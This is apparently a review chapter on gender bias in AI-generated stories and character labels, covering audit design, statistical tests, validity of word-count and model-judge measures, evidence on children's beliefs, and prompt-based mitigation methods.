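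In *Rewriting Stories with LLMs*, Silva, Brandão and Moro (2025) had two small models continue sentences from 840 older Portuguese-language literary works. Both models wrote too many male characters, and sometimes exaggerated the imbalance in the originals. They associated men with thought and work, and women with emotion and the home. Prompts designed to reduce the bias produced more neutral descriptions but also made the characters' gender harder to infer. If the measured gap shrinks after such a prompt, the models may have written more women, or the software may have recognised fewer of the men.

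### Non-binary characters and neo-pronouns

Models rarely create a non-binary character unless a prompt asks for one. In Gnadt and colleagues' German descriptions of a person with no stated gender, software and a second model agreed on "male" or "female" for 91% to 99% of the characters. The remaining 1% to 9% includes neutral wording and classification errors, so the share of non-binary characters must be smaller. When a prompt does ask for a non-binary character, the text tends to focus on the character's gender, as in the ChatGPT stories about misgendering and Cheng and colleagues' self-descriptions. Non-binary characters in stories about something else, such as solving a crime, are therefore likely to be rare whether or not the prompt asks for one.

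Many audits leave out non-binary people, so they cannot measure bias in how models treat them. Van der Linden and colleagues left them out because the labour statistics they used for comparison have no non-binary category.

Some non-binary people use neo-pronouns, such as "xe" or "ze", instead of "he", "she" or "they". Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, tested how readily models connect five of these pronouns with good qualities. They used short sentences such as "she is a cautious person", hid the pronoun, and calculated

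association = log(probability of the pronoun with the trait visible / probability with the trait hidden too).

Dividing by the second probability corrects for the fact that "xe" is rare in any sentence.

Most of the seven models, all from the older BERT family, showed little or no difference between neo-pronouns and words for women or men. The two versions of ALBERT were the exceptions. In the smaller one, the gap for words about empathy was 8.1 between male words and neo-pronouns, but only 0.2 between male and female words. Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model that can write stories, similarly showed no significant difference between women and men but a medium to large bias against neo-pronouns for every trait. Comparing only women with men can therefore fail to detect bias against non-binary people.

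The cause could be prejudice or unfamiliarity. If "xe" was rare in a model's training text, the model might connect it weakly with every adjective, good or bad, and the main test could not distinguish this from prejudice because it used only positive traits. When Shrestha and colleagues added negative traits to a separate test of women and men with another model, most of the bias disappeared. Adding negative traits to the neo-pronoun test would help to separate the two explanations. The test would still use single sentences without a plot, so it could not show whether a model would make a character called "xe" the hero, or keep using the right pronoun to the end of the story.

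## How to audit these tasks, and how far the measurements can be trusted

An audit is a planned test of whether a system treats groups differently. The plan matters a great deal: GPT-4o wrote mostly women in one audit and hardly any females in another, which used different requests and counted different things. An auditor should settle such choices before seeing any results. Suppose a game studio wants a model to read plot summaries and label characters as "rescued captive" or "hero". The audit could go like this:

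1. State the harm and the standard. The studio might worry that its catalogue will present women as passive, and require a label to stay the same when only the gender changes.
2. Choose the texts and models. The summaries should resemble the ones the studio will really use, and some should be ambiguous, because that is where gender is most likely to tip the label. The auditor also records each model's exact version, since a developer can update a model without renaming it.
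3. Vary one factor. The auditor swaps the character's gender and leaves everything else alone.
4. Repeat each run, including runs in which nothing changes.
5. Measure the outcome. Here that means recording the label of every character in the summary, because changing one person's gender can alter the verdict on another.
6. Compare the measurements with what readers see in the same texts.
7. Test whether chance could explain the difference.
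8. Report the results for each role and group, with the number of cases behind each percentage.

Choosing a fairness standard involves values as well as statistics. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. They argue that disputes about fairness formulas are often disputes about values, and that people affected by a system can join these debates more easily if researchers say so openly. An auditor who reports only that a model "passed" leaves out the value judgement behind the chosen standard.

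### A worked example with 200 pairs

Imagine that the studio's auditor writes 200 plots, each in a female and a male version, and gets these invented results:

| | Man labelled captive | Man labelled hero |
|---|---|---|
| Woman labelled captive | 70 | 24 |
| Woman labelled hero | 10 | 96 |

The label stays the same in 166 pairs. In 24 pairs the woman is a captive and the man a hero, and in 10 pairs it is the other way round. If gender had no consistent effect, each changed pair would be like a coin toss, and the 34 changes would split into about 17 and 17. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

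χ² = (24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 14² / 34 ≈ 5.8

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. With so few changes, an exact calculation of the coin-toss probability is safer, and it gives 0.024. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test uses only the pairs whose label changed. An auditor who forgot the pairing would compare 94 captives among 200 women with 80 among 200 men, get a p-value of about 0.16, and probably conclude there was nothing to report. Pairing helps by removing the differences between plots, which affect the label far more than gender does.

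The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Women are captives in 47% of the plots and men in 40%, a gap of 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13 points. If the same 34 changes had come from 2,000 pairs, the p-value would be the same but the gap would be only 0.7 points.

### Why identical prompts need rerunning

A model can label the same text differently from one run to the next. The auditor therefore needs to know how many labels would have changed without a swap, and can find out by running each original twice.

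This matters most when the changes go in both directions. Suppose the 34 changes had split 17 to 17, so that McNemar's statistic was zero. If rerunning the originals also changed about 34 labels, there would be no sign that gender mattered. But if it changed only 6, gender would be affecting the labels in a way that differed between plots. For example, the model might favour "captive" for women in kidnapping stories and for men in prison stories. McNemar's test would miss this because it detects only a consistent shift in one direction.

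Small effects can also change direction between runs. In the five sets of bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected from GPT-4.1, agency words were about 2% less common for sons than for daughters in one set and about 3% more common in another. Someone who ran the experiment once could have reported either result. Communion words were less common for sons in all five sets.

However, repeated runs do not count as extra plots. If the studio's auditor ran every pair five times and got the same labels each time, there would be 120 changes one way and 50 the other. Treating these as independent would give χ² = 70² / 170 ≈ 28.8 and a p-value below one in ten million, although the evidence would still come from the same 34 plots. A better method is to take the most common label from the five runs of each version and count each plot once.

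### Testing 72 tropes at once

The example has only two labels, but a studio that used the 72 character types from the film studies might run a separate test for each one. Even if gender had no effect on any of them, we would expect 5% of the tests, or three to four, to produce p-values below 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 97.5%.

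The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 72 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 72 ≈ 0.0007, so the p-value of 0.016 from the worked example would no longer count as significant. The 34 changes would have to split about 28 to 6 to reach significance. Holm's method, which Muthukumarana and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 72, the next by 71 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05.

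Either correction requires a much larger audit. A trope would need at least 12 changed pairs, all in the same direction, to pass the Bonferroni threshold. If 17% of pairs change, as in the example, that means about 70 pairs for each trope and roughly 5,000 in total. An auditor who can't test that many pairs could check one broader claim chosen in advance, such as whether women get the female-leaning tropes more often than men do when the plots are the same.

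Muthukumarana and colleagues tested differences in word counts with a permutation test. They shuffled the "daughter" and "son" labels 2,000 times among stories with the same model, country and narrator, and counted how often the shuffled labels gave a difference as large as the real one. The smallest p-value this test can produce is 1/2,001. Multiplying that by 72 to correct for testing 72 tropes would give 0.036, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so 2,000 shuffles would be only just enough.

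### What a word count measures

Significance tests account for chance, and rerunning a prompt reveals random errors, but neither detects errors that skew every result in the same way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes these systematic errors, which make a measure invalid, from random errors, which make it unreliable.

Systematic errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the groups being compared. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites. Women and men both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. If everybody added two centimetres, the difference between the average woman and the average man would still be right. Because men add more, the difference looks too large. A measure that overstated agency more for male characters than for female ones would create a gap in the same way.

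Agency is a construct, an idea that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from something they can count. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity to check before trusting such an inference. This is how they might apply to a count of agency words:

| Aspect | What to check | Example from fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | A timid bystander should not outscore the heroine |
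| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole idea | Agency words may miss who resolves the crisis |
| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with other sound measures | Scores should rise and fall with readers' ratings |
| Discriminant validity | Whether it picks up something else | Hindi verb forms can reveal a narrator's gender without any stereotype |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts something outside the measure | Readers should later remember a high-scoring heroine as capable |
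| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports well-established findings | It should find men more agentic in traditional tales |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on it | A developer could raise the score by calling every heroine "brave" |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some of these and badly on others.

### Comparing word counts with readers

Muthukumarana and colleagues checked convergent validity on 50 pairs of bedtime stories, one for a daughter and one for a son. Three people read each pair and rated which story had more of each of five qualities, from −2 (much more in the first) to +2 (much more in the second). The researchers told them to judge the characters' actions and the overall message instead of looking for particular words.

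The readers largely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.80 for agency, communion, ability and family. It was 0.85 for career, but only 13 pairs contained enough about work to be rated on it.

The word counts agreed with these ratings much less consistently. For communion, the correlation between the difference in word counts and the readers' median rating was 0.67, so the count was a reasonable guide to which story seemed warmer. The correlation was only 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and the margins of error for all three included zero. The researchers could not check the career count because its eight-word dictionary matched only two words in the sample.

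The agency count's weaker match with readers' judgments could be partly due to the stories' length. At about 33 agency words per 1,000, a 150-word story has around five, so one extra "strong" or "determined" changes the count by a fifth. These random errors would average out over the whole collection. But communion words are only about 50% more common, and their count matched readers' judgments far better, so story length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A hero can also show initiative through ordinary verbs, such as "climbed" or "asked", that may not be in a dictionary of agency words.

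The extra agency words in stories for sons are therefore weak evidence that readers would find the characters more active. The communion result is more reliable. The choice of readers is also a limitation, because all three were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds. They may have agreed partly because they were so similar, and parents or children elsewhere might read the stories differently.

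### Models as judges

Paying people to read thousands of stories is expensive, so many researchers use a model judge. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave GPT Astra-6 the same 50 pairs and the same criteria as their readers. They measured its agreement with the readers' median ratings by weighted kappa, where 0 is again chance, 1 is perfect, and larger disagreements count for more. Kappa was between 0.18 and 0.36 on the four qualities other than career. Kappa and alpha are different measures, so these figures can't be compared directly with the readers' 0.76 to 0.80, but the gap is too wide to ignore. A model judge could still be useful for simpler tasks, such as identifying the villain, if an auditor checked it on that task.

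Typing errors can also make a judge report bias where it previously reported none. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, using a language model's 3,822 answers to loaded questions. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge decided whether each answer favoured the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added typing errors to up to three in ten words, without changing the meaning, and had the judge decide again.

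| Judge | Neutral verdicts that became one-sided | One-sided verdicts that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama had called 55% of the clean answers neutral, so it had similar numbers of neutral and one-sided verdicts to change. It changed about 11% of the neutral verdicts and 0.1% of the one-sided ones. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole passage to call it neutral, while one surviving fragment can be enough for a one-sided verdict. The split for GPT-5.4 is close enough to even that chance could explain it.

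Ryu and colleagues counted any move from neutral to one side as bias, whether or not that side matched a stereotype. The 3,822 answers came from only 42 questions. When the researchers counted each question once, using a heavier mixture of errors, changes toward one side still outnumbered changes toward neutral for Llama in 41 of the 42. Gender was the least affected of seven topics under that mixture, with 39 neutral verdicts becoming one-sided across the four judges, compared with 102 for religion.

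Stories by current models seldom contain many typing errors, but scanned novels, subtitles and forum posts do. Automatic gender-swapping can also introduce errors that the original story doesn't have. If a judge then finds more bias in the swapped version, those errors could be the cause. Adding similar errors to the original would make the comparison fairer.

### When the judge shares the stereotype

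A model judge may have learned the same stereotypes as the model it judges. If both associate worrying with mothers, the first will write anxious mothers and the second may not flag them. Agreement between several judges offers limited reassurance. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking a measure against other poorly tested ones gives "a false sense of security". Their example is a tool that predicts reoffending from arrests. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use arrests, even though all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest and count arrests of innocent people.

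*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence against the broader worry that models mostly reproduce the views of dominant groups. Three models rated comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts for each task. The study compared more than 75,000 of these labels with labels from people whose gender, race and education were known. The models did not consistently agree more with any one group. For instance, they agreed more often with white raters on offensiveness, but more often with non-white raters in one of the two toxicity tasks. The largest differences were only about five percentage points from an even balance. The level of disagreement among the human raters predicted whether a model would agree with a given rater far better than the rater's demographics did.

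Brown and colleagues tested whose opinions the models matched, not whether the models treated female and male characters alike, so their result covers only part of the problem for fiction. If women and men both tend to overlook a heroine's planning, a model with the same habit will match both groups' opinions equally well.

An auditor can measure the judge's own bias with a gender-swap test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge is given 100 stories, each in a male-lead and a female-lead version, and labels the lead resourceful in 70 of the male versions and 60 of the female ones. Since the plots are identical, the 10-point gap comes from the judge. If the same judge then rates a model's male leads as resourceful 15 points more often than its female leads, perhaps only 5 points come from the stories. This subtraction is rough, because the judge's bias may be stronger in some plots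 than in others, but it is better than attributing all 15 points to the model that wrote the stories. Using judges from different developers also helps, because results can vary between judges, as they did when two judges measured how often GPT-4o made the woman the lead.

### Short tests and long stories

A quicker option is to use a short standard test, or benchmark, instead of stories. *Bias in Language Models* compared one such benchmark with three longer tasks. The benchmark gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities that the next word will be male or female. In the longer tasks, models wrote short profiles of imaginary product users, exercises for people learning English, and bedtime stories about children who grow up to have various jobs. All four tests used the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

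The researchers scored each test in three ways. With m and f as the male and female shares for an occupation, the scores were averages over all the occupations of:

- neutrality: |m − f|, the distance from an even split in either direction
- skew: m − f, which is positive if the model leans towards men overall
- stereotype: the share that fits the occupation's majority gender minus the share that does not

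They then ranked seven models from least to most biased. If the benchmark were a good guide, its ranking would match those from the longer tasks, and the correlations would be close to 1:

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12. The researchers also compared the models on each score, and in nine comparisons the model that looked least biased on the benchmark never looked least biased on the longer tasks. Scores on the longer tasks were hardly better at predicting one another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. That comparison included two more models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, whose next-word probabilities the researchers could not get.

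Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, because a single rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Choosing models at random would give no matches in nine comparisons about a quarter of the time. The models, which include Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, are several generations old. The study therefore gives a studio no reason to rely on a short test, though it does not prove that short tests are useless. The same caution applies to a good result on a different writing task. The studio should test the requests its writers will make, in several wordings. When the researchers reworded the prompts for the Llama 2 models, scores on the short benchmark varied more than scores on any of the longer tasks.

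### Famous stories

A model that recognises a famous story may repeat what it has learned about a character instead of reading the text, which can distort a labelling audit. Jiang and Ferraro (2024) tested this in *Beyond Math* by giving the main characters in well-known television scripts and novels new names, usually Chinese ones. In scripts from the crime series *CSI*, GPT-4o had to find every mention of the culprit. Its score fell from 50.1 to 32.9 after the renaming, and the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 14 and 15 points. When GPT-4o had to identify the speakers in other television shows, renaming the characters reduced its accuracy from 78.2% to 32.0%.

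The new names did not seem to make the texts much harder for people. Three volunteers answered 100 questions about television scripts, first with the old names and then with the new ones. The two who had never seen the series scored within three points of their earlier results, and the one who knew it scored about seven points lower. None thought any question had become impossible to answer.

The *CSI* result is more useful here, partly because finding a culprit is similar to assigning a story role. The speaker test may also have changed more than the names. The replacements Jiang and Ferraro list for the *Friends* characters also switch their genders, so Monica becomes a man called Bojing. Some of the drop could come from the mismatch between the new genders and the old dialogue.

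A gender-swap test can miss bias when the model recognises the story. If a model recognises Cinderella in both versions and gives her usual label each time, the labels match, even though the model may treat unfamiliar women and men differently. Suppose the model in the worked example recognised 100 of the 200 plots and never changed its label for those. All the changes would then come from the other 100 plots, where the gap between women and men would be 14 points, compared with 7 across all 200.

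A model can also appear biased because it recognizes a story. If the female version keeps the name Cinderella and the male version is called Edmund, the model might draw on memorized details of the tale for Cinderella but rely on the text for Edmund. Telling the model to ignore what it has memorized only partly solves this. When Jiang and Ferraro told GPT-4o to use relationships, events and personality instead of recalling who said each line, it still identified about 70% of the speakers when the original names were left in.

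An auditor who cannot use newly written plots can rename the character in both versions, for example to Edith and Edmund, and then ask the model which story each version comes from. If the model gives the right title, the auditor can report that story's labels separately.

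## Evidence of harm, and methods for reducing the bias

A biased label or description can affect people only through its use. Labels are used mostly in research and in systems that imitate characters, while many of the people who read generated stories are children.

### Where labels and stories end up

Researchers have long counted the characters in films and television by type. Beauregard and colleagues cite counts showing that in 2024, for the first time, the share of films with a woman in the leading role was higher than women's share of the US population. But in big-budget family films, the female share of leads fell from 48% in 2019 to 35% in 2023.

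A language model could extend such counts to thousands of stories, but its errors would distort them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 heroes are women, and a model recognises 95% of the male heroes but only 75% of the female ones. It will find 570 men and 300 women, so women will seem to be 34% of heroes instead of 40%. If a later version recognises 90% of the women, their measured share will rise to 39%, and a scholar might mistake this for progress in fiction.

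Trope labels can also shape how a chatbot talks. An early example is ALOHA, a system that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *ALOHA*, designed to imitate a fictional character without seeing any of that character's lines. They collected 45,821 characters and 12,815 tropes from TV Tropes, with about 21 tropes per character. The system worked in three steps:

1. It summarised each character's tropes as 36 numbers, so that characters with similar tropes had similar numbers.
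2. It found the characters most similar to the one it had to imitate.
3. It learned from those characters' dialogue to pick the most fitting of 20 possible replies. Its input included eight of the target character's tropes, written as statements such as "I am jerkass".

If contributors had labelled Ruth Hallam a "hot scientist" and an otherwise identical Martin an "absent-minded professor", ALOHA could have modelled their speech on different characters. One label among 21 would make little difference, but a consistent bias across many labels could make a large one. Li and colleagues report that the system's accuracy was stable across characters and genres, but they measured whether it picked the line the character really said, not whether the tropes were stereotyped. Developers can now describe a character in a model's prompt instead, but a stereotyped description would affect the character's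 speech in the same way.

Story tools reach children more directly. Google's Gemini Storybook lets parents and teachers create illustrated, personalised stories, according to UW iSchool's *AI nearly erases female animal characters in kids' stories* (2026). People also publish generated books. Finkley and colleagues mention an early example, *Alice and Sparkle*, a children's book with words and illustrations by AI. Any harm would probably build up over many stories, for example if neutral wording left a child with hardly any female animals to read about.

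### What stories do to children's beliefs

Much of the evidence on media and stereotypes is correlational. Beauregard and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of three studies, which found that children who watched more television expressed more stereotypes. They also cite a study of 132 mothers, which found that preschoolers who watched more superhero films did more play-fighting. The films may encourage play-fighting, but children who like play-fighting may also choose those films.

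Experiments can separate these explanations. For *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (2022), Block, Gonzalez and colleagues read two very short stories to each of 336 children aged 6 to 11. One group heard that boys who liked maths grew up to have mathematical jobs, and girls who liked reading grew up to have literary ones. A second group heard the same stories with the genders swapped, and a third heard about swimming and tennis. The children then used two buttons to sort pictures of boys and girls and words about maths and reading. A child who was faster when boys and maths shared a button got a positive score.

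The average score was 0.20 after the stereotyped stories, 0.10 after the sports stories and 0.02 after the swapped ones. The gap between the stereotyped and swapped versions is about half a standard deviation, and the stories very probably caused it, because the researchers assigned children to these two groups at random. The sports group is a weaker comparison because the researchers tested it some months later, so it is less certain how much of the gap comes from stereotyped stories strengthening the association and how much from swapped ones weakening it. The stories had no significant effect on how strongly the children associated maths with themselves. The children took the test straight after the stories, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

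Stories can also give children associations they did not have before. Seitz, Lenhart and Rübsam (2020), in *The effects of gendered information in stories on preschool children’s development*, read 28 short stories to each of 40 German children aged three to six. The stories used made-up words, such as "bilago", for unknown objects and activities. Children tended to think a bilago was for boys if the main character was a boy. They also tended to think this, though less strongly, if the character had a made-up, genderless name but the story mentioned typically masculine activities. They were more interested in the unknown activity when the main character shared their gender. The sample is small, but each child heard every type of story, so differences between children cannot explain the result.

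Research on stories that break stereotypes has found longer-lasting effects. *Boys and girls can play* (Segura-Nebot, de Lemus and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 101, 126, 67 and 232 children. After an intervention built on such stories, children were less likely to reserve toys and jobs for one gender, and in the largest study the effect remained two weeks later. The researchers recommend combining the stories with discussion, so a parent who only reads aloud might see a smaller effect. *Sexist textbooks*, an automated analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, describes the causal evidence on biased textbooks as limited. It cites one exception, from Bangladesh, where children given gender-sensitive stories became more likely to agree that boys and girls should both do chores and both play football.

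These experiments make it plausible that generated stories could influence children, but their stories were much more blatantly stereotyped than typical generated ones. Block and colleagues' stereotyped stories associated every boy with maths and every girl with reading. In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, stories for daughters had only about one more sociable word each than stories for sons. However, a child may hear a new story every night, so small differences could add up.

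No experiment yet seems to have measured children's beliefs after they heard ordinary AI-written stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their results do not establish psychological harm to children. The results also do not show that models exaggerate the stereotypes in human-written stories, and the picture book that a generated story replaces may be no less stereotyped. Corvi and colleagues count producing the stereotype as a harm in itself, so these gaps in the evidence would not settle the question of harm for them.

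### Readers who choose and writers who get help

One possible defence of male leads is commercial, since many people in publishing believe that men avoid books about women. *Causal Effect of Character Gender on Readers' Preferences* (Bologna, Lundberg and Wilkens, 2025) tested this belief with 3,000 people in the United States, 2,983 of whom were included in the analysis. Everyone read two passages of about 500 words, one about Sam going on a hike and one about Alex drawing in a coffee shop. One character, chosen at random, was "she" and the other was "he". Participants then chose which story they would continue reading.

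Men chose the hike story 76% of the time when its lead, Sam, was a woman and 75% when Sam was a man, an estimated effect of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 5.1). Women chose it 77% of the time when Sam was a woman and 70% when Sam was a man, an estimated effect of 6.2 points (1.7 to 10.6). Making the lead a woman therefore had no detectable effect on the story's appeal to men and slightly increased its appeal to women.

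The experiment used only two passages, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about fiction in general. It also measured what people wanted to read, not what they believed afterwards. In the coffee-shop story as printed, several uses of "he" have no female alternative. If participants saw that text, the female Alex was sometimes referred to as "he", which could have weakened the effect.

In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a very short story labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, or unlabelled. The labels had no reliable effect on how much readers enjoyed the story or how original they thought it was. Like the Sam and Alex experiment, this one did not measure stereotypes.

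The most direct evidence that a biased model can influence people comes from *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), a study in which 414 people wrote short stories, some of them with next-word suggestions like those on a phone. Within each story, the suggestions either always followed a stereotype (a doctor is "he") or always went against it ("she"). In some scenarios, suggestions against the stereotype led to more stories that broke it. But writers rejected these suggestions more often, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. Baumler and Daumé consider this an upper limit on what unbiased suggestions could achieve, since a real product would not oppose stereotypes every time. The limit may not apply to tools that suggest whole paragraphs, which can influence writers more.

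In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 university students wrote career plans for invented graduates, whose biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a model instructed to consider only the person's experience and skills, and some used a model secretly instructed to stereotype.

| Help from a model | Careers that matched the gender stereotype | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women |
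|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 75% | 63% |
| Neutral instruction | 39% | 68% | 64% |
| Stereotyping instruction | 71% | 72% | 48% |

The stereotyping model mainly reduced the agency in essays about women. None of the 42 students who used it reported anything unusual about its suggestions. The experiment shows that bias can enter a person's writing unnoticed. It doesn't measure how much bias normally does so, because the researchers made this model much more biased than an ordinary assistant.

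### Asking for balance

The simplest way to change what a model writes is to instruct it. The neutral instruction in Hossain and colleagues' experiment seems to have worked well on agency, where the remaining gender gap was small enough to be due to chance. It worked less well on careers. When the model wrote essays by itself under this instruction, it treated both genders alike but favored male-dominated jobs, recommending them to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. No group in the experiment used the model without a special instruction, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the neutral wording helped.

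*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) compared a direct request for balance with a more elaborate method called BAME. The researchers asked three models for sets of 24 very short stories, each set about people in one of 25 groups of occupations. The plain prompt said only that the characters should have an ethnicity and a gender. The direct request added that the stories should reflect an "equal and balanced proportion" of both.

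BAME starts with the stories from the plain prompt. The researchers count the characters, show the model the result and ask it to explain the pattern. They then put its explanation into a new request for balanced stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, suggested that its many white and Asian managers might come from Western media and literature. Such explanations may not identify the real cause. Dimgba and colleagues treat them only as text that can help improve the next prompt, not as evidence of human-like reasoning.

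Gender was close to balanced from the start, with 51.5% women for all three models. The researchers therefore also counted the occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men:

| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | BAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

BAME worked best for Claude, but the simple request worked better for Llama. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with BAME than with the plain prompt, and all 17 of its unbalanced groups had more women than men. Each occupational group accounts for 4 percentage points, so the fall from 40% to 32% is a difference of only two groups and could easily be chance.

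Even the plain prompt produced unusually balanced batches. If each character's gender were a coin toss, a batch of 24 would split exactly 12 to 12 only about 16% of the time. The models were probably balancing each list as they wrote it. These results may not carry over to requests for a single story, where there is no such list to balance.

Ethnicity was further from the target, which was 25% each for characters of African, Asian or Pacific Islander, European, and Hispanic or Latino descent. The researchers measured the distance from this target with

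TVD = ½ × Σ |observed share − target share|.

If the shares were 15%, 45%, 30% and 10%, the result would be (10 + 20 + 5 + 15) / 2 = 25%, meaning a quarter of the characters would have to change group to reach the target. GPT-4 Turbo's score improved only from 23.5% to 20.3%.

The researchers also divided the observed share of each combination of gender and ethnicity by its target share, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. Using BAME instead of the simple request narrowed the range of ratios from 0.5–1.8 to 0.7–1.3 for Claude and from 0.6–1.8 to 0.85–1.3 for Llama. For GPT-4 Turbo, the range changed from 0.65–2.0 to 0.63–1.8, so its most underrepresented combination ended up slightly further from the target.

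These improvements may not come from the explanations. The BAME prompt also included an instruction to balance genders "within each ethnicity", which the simple request lacked, and the last measure captures this balance. Adding those three words to the simple request would be an easy way to test this. The BAME prompt did not seem to make the stories worse. The researchers reviewed 600 stories from the plain prompt and 600 from BAME, and gave both sets top average marks for coherence and for following the prompt. But most stories were only one to three sentences long, which leaves little room for plot errors.

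### Changing the labelling task

Most remedies for biased labels are still proposals. Earlier experiments suggest how they might work, but did not test whether they make trope labels fairer.

One proposal is to hide names and pronouns, so that the model reads about "Character A" instead of Dr Ruth Hallam. This removes the most obvious signs of gender, but a neutral description can still suggest it, just as the German preschoolers inferred a character's gender from the activities in a story when the name gave no clue. Hiding names can also make labels less accurate, as renaming the characters did in Jiang and Ferraro's *CSI* test. In a story about who may inherit an estate, hiding gender could remove the point of the plot.

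The closest test of hiding is Jaipersaud and colleagues' two-step method, which made ratings less sensitive to the characters' demographics but also less accurate.

Another proposal is to define labels by what happens in the plot. A researcher could ask whether somebody holds Hallam captive, who frees her and whether she contributes to her own rescue, instead of asking whether she is a damsel in distress. Hallam is held captive, her assistant frees her, and she helps by tapping on the pipes. The answers should be the same for Martin. This wouldn't necessarily make the model more accurate, since definitions did not improve ChatGPT's trope labels in Su and colleagues' film test. Replacing the old labels entirely would also lose information, because a historian of the damsel in distress needs to know which captives are women. Recording the plot function and the traditional trope separately would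 avoid that.

A third option is to allow several labels, or none. Hallam could then be labelled both a rescued captive and an absent-minded professor, so her gender could not affect the choice between them. However, models can assign too many labels, as LLaMA-2 did in the same film test. Allowing no label can also skew the results if the model leaves one gender unlabelled more often. For example, if it gives no label to 30 of 100 women but only 10 of 100 men, women will make up 70 of the 160 labelled characters, or 44%. An auditor should therefore check how often the model gives no label, as well as which labels it gives.

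The last proposal is to send disputed cases to human readers. A case could count as disputed if several models label it differently or if the label changes with the character's gender. However, human review does not always reduce bias. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people matched biographies to occupations, with or without suggestions from a biased system. The people and the software together were less biased than either alone with one type of system, but more biased than either alone with another.

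How a system explains its suggestions can also affect whether people follow stereotypes. In a similar experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, also described by Baumler and Daumé, people trusted the system less and tended to go against the stereotype when its explanations highlighted words related to gender. When the explanations highlighted words related to the job, people's decisions followed stereotypes more than they did without any help. It would be sensible for reviewers to read the text and choose a label before seeing the model's choice. They should also check some cases where the models agree, since the models may share a bias.

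### Why equal numbers are not enough

Most of the BAME results concern how many characters belong to each group. A batch with 12 women and 12 men would get a perfect score even if all the women were helpers and all the men were leaders. Muthukumarana and colleagues requested as many stories for daughters as for sons, but the vocabulary still leaned towards the stereotypes. Role counts can also mislead. Raters tended to see Beauregard and colleagues' heroic women as more masculine than other women.

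A request for balance could cover traits and plot roles as well as numbers, for example by asking that women and men solve problems equally often. Dimgba and colleagues found a hint that prompts can change traits. For Asian characters, Claude often used words like "patient" and "explained" under the plain prompt, but "led" and "optimized" with BAME. This comparison of frequent words was informal and concerned ethnicity, not gender.

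A writer could also decide what a character wants, does and is good at, and then choose the gender by coin toss. Over many characters, this would give roughly equal numbers of male and female characters and break the link between gender and traits. The coin toss would suit a cast of engineers or talking bears better than a story about pregnancy or a medieval convent. The method is also untested, and a model given the gender could still add stereotyped details when writing the full story.

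### When a writer asks for a stereotype

All of these remedies still allow a model to write stereotyped characters. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when a request doesn't specify a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. This principle allows for personalisation, such as a story about a princess for a girl whose father says she loves princesses. If he says only that he has a daughter, the same story would rest on a guess about what she likes.

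In fiction for adults, too, a model should write the stereotypes a user requests without adding others. A novelist may want a helpless damsel for a parody, a ditzy secretary for a satire of a 1960s office, or a stereotyped heroine who surprises everyone in the last chapter. A model that quietly made the damsel resourceful would spoil the parody. But a request for a damsel in distress does not specify that she is beautiful or that every guard is a man, and a request for a nurse does not specify a woman.

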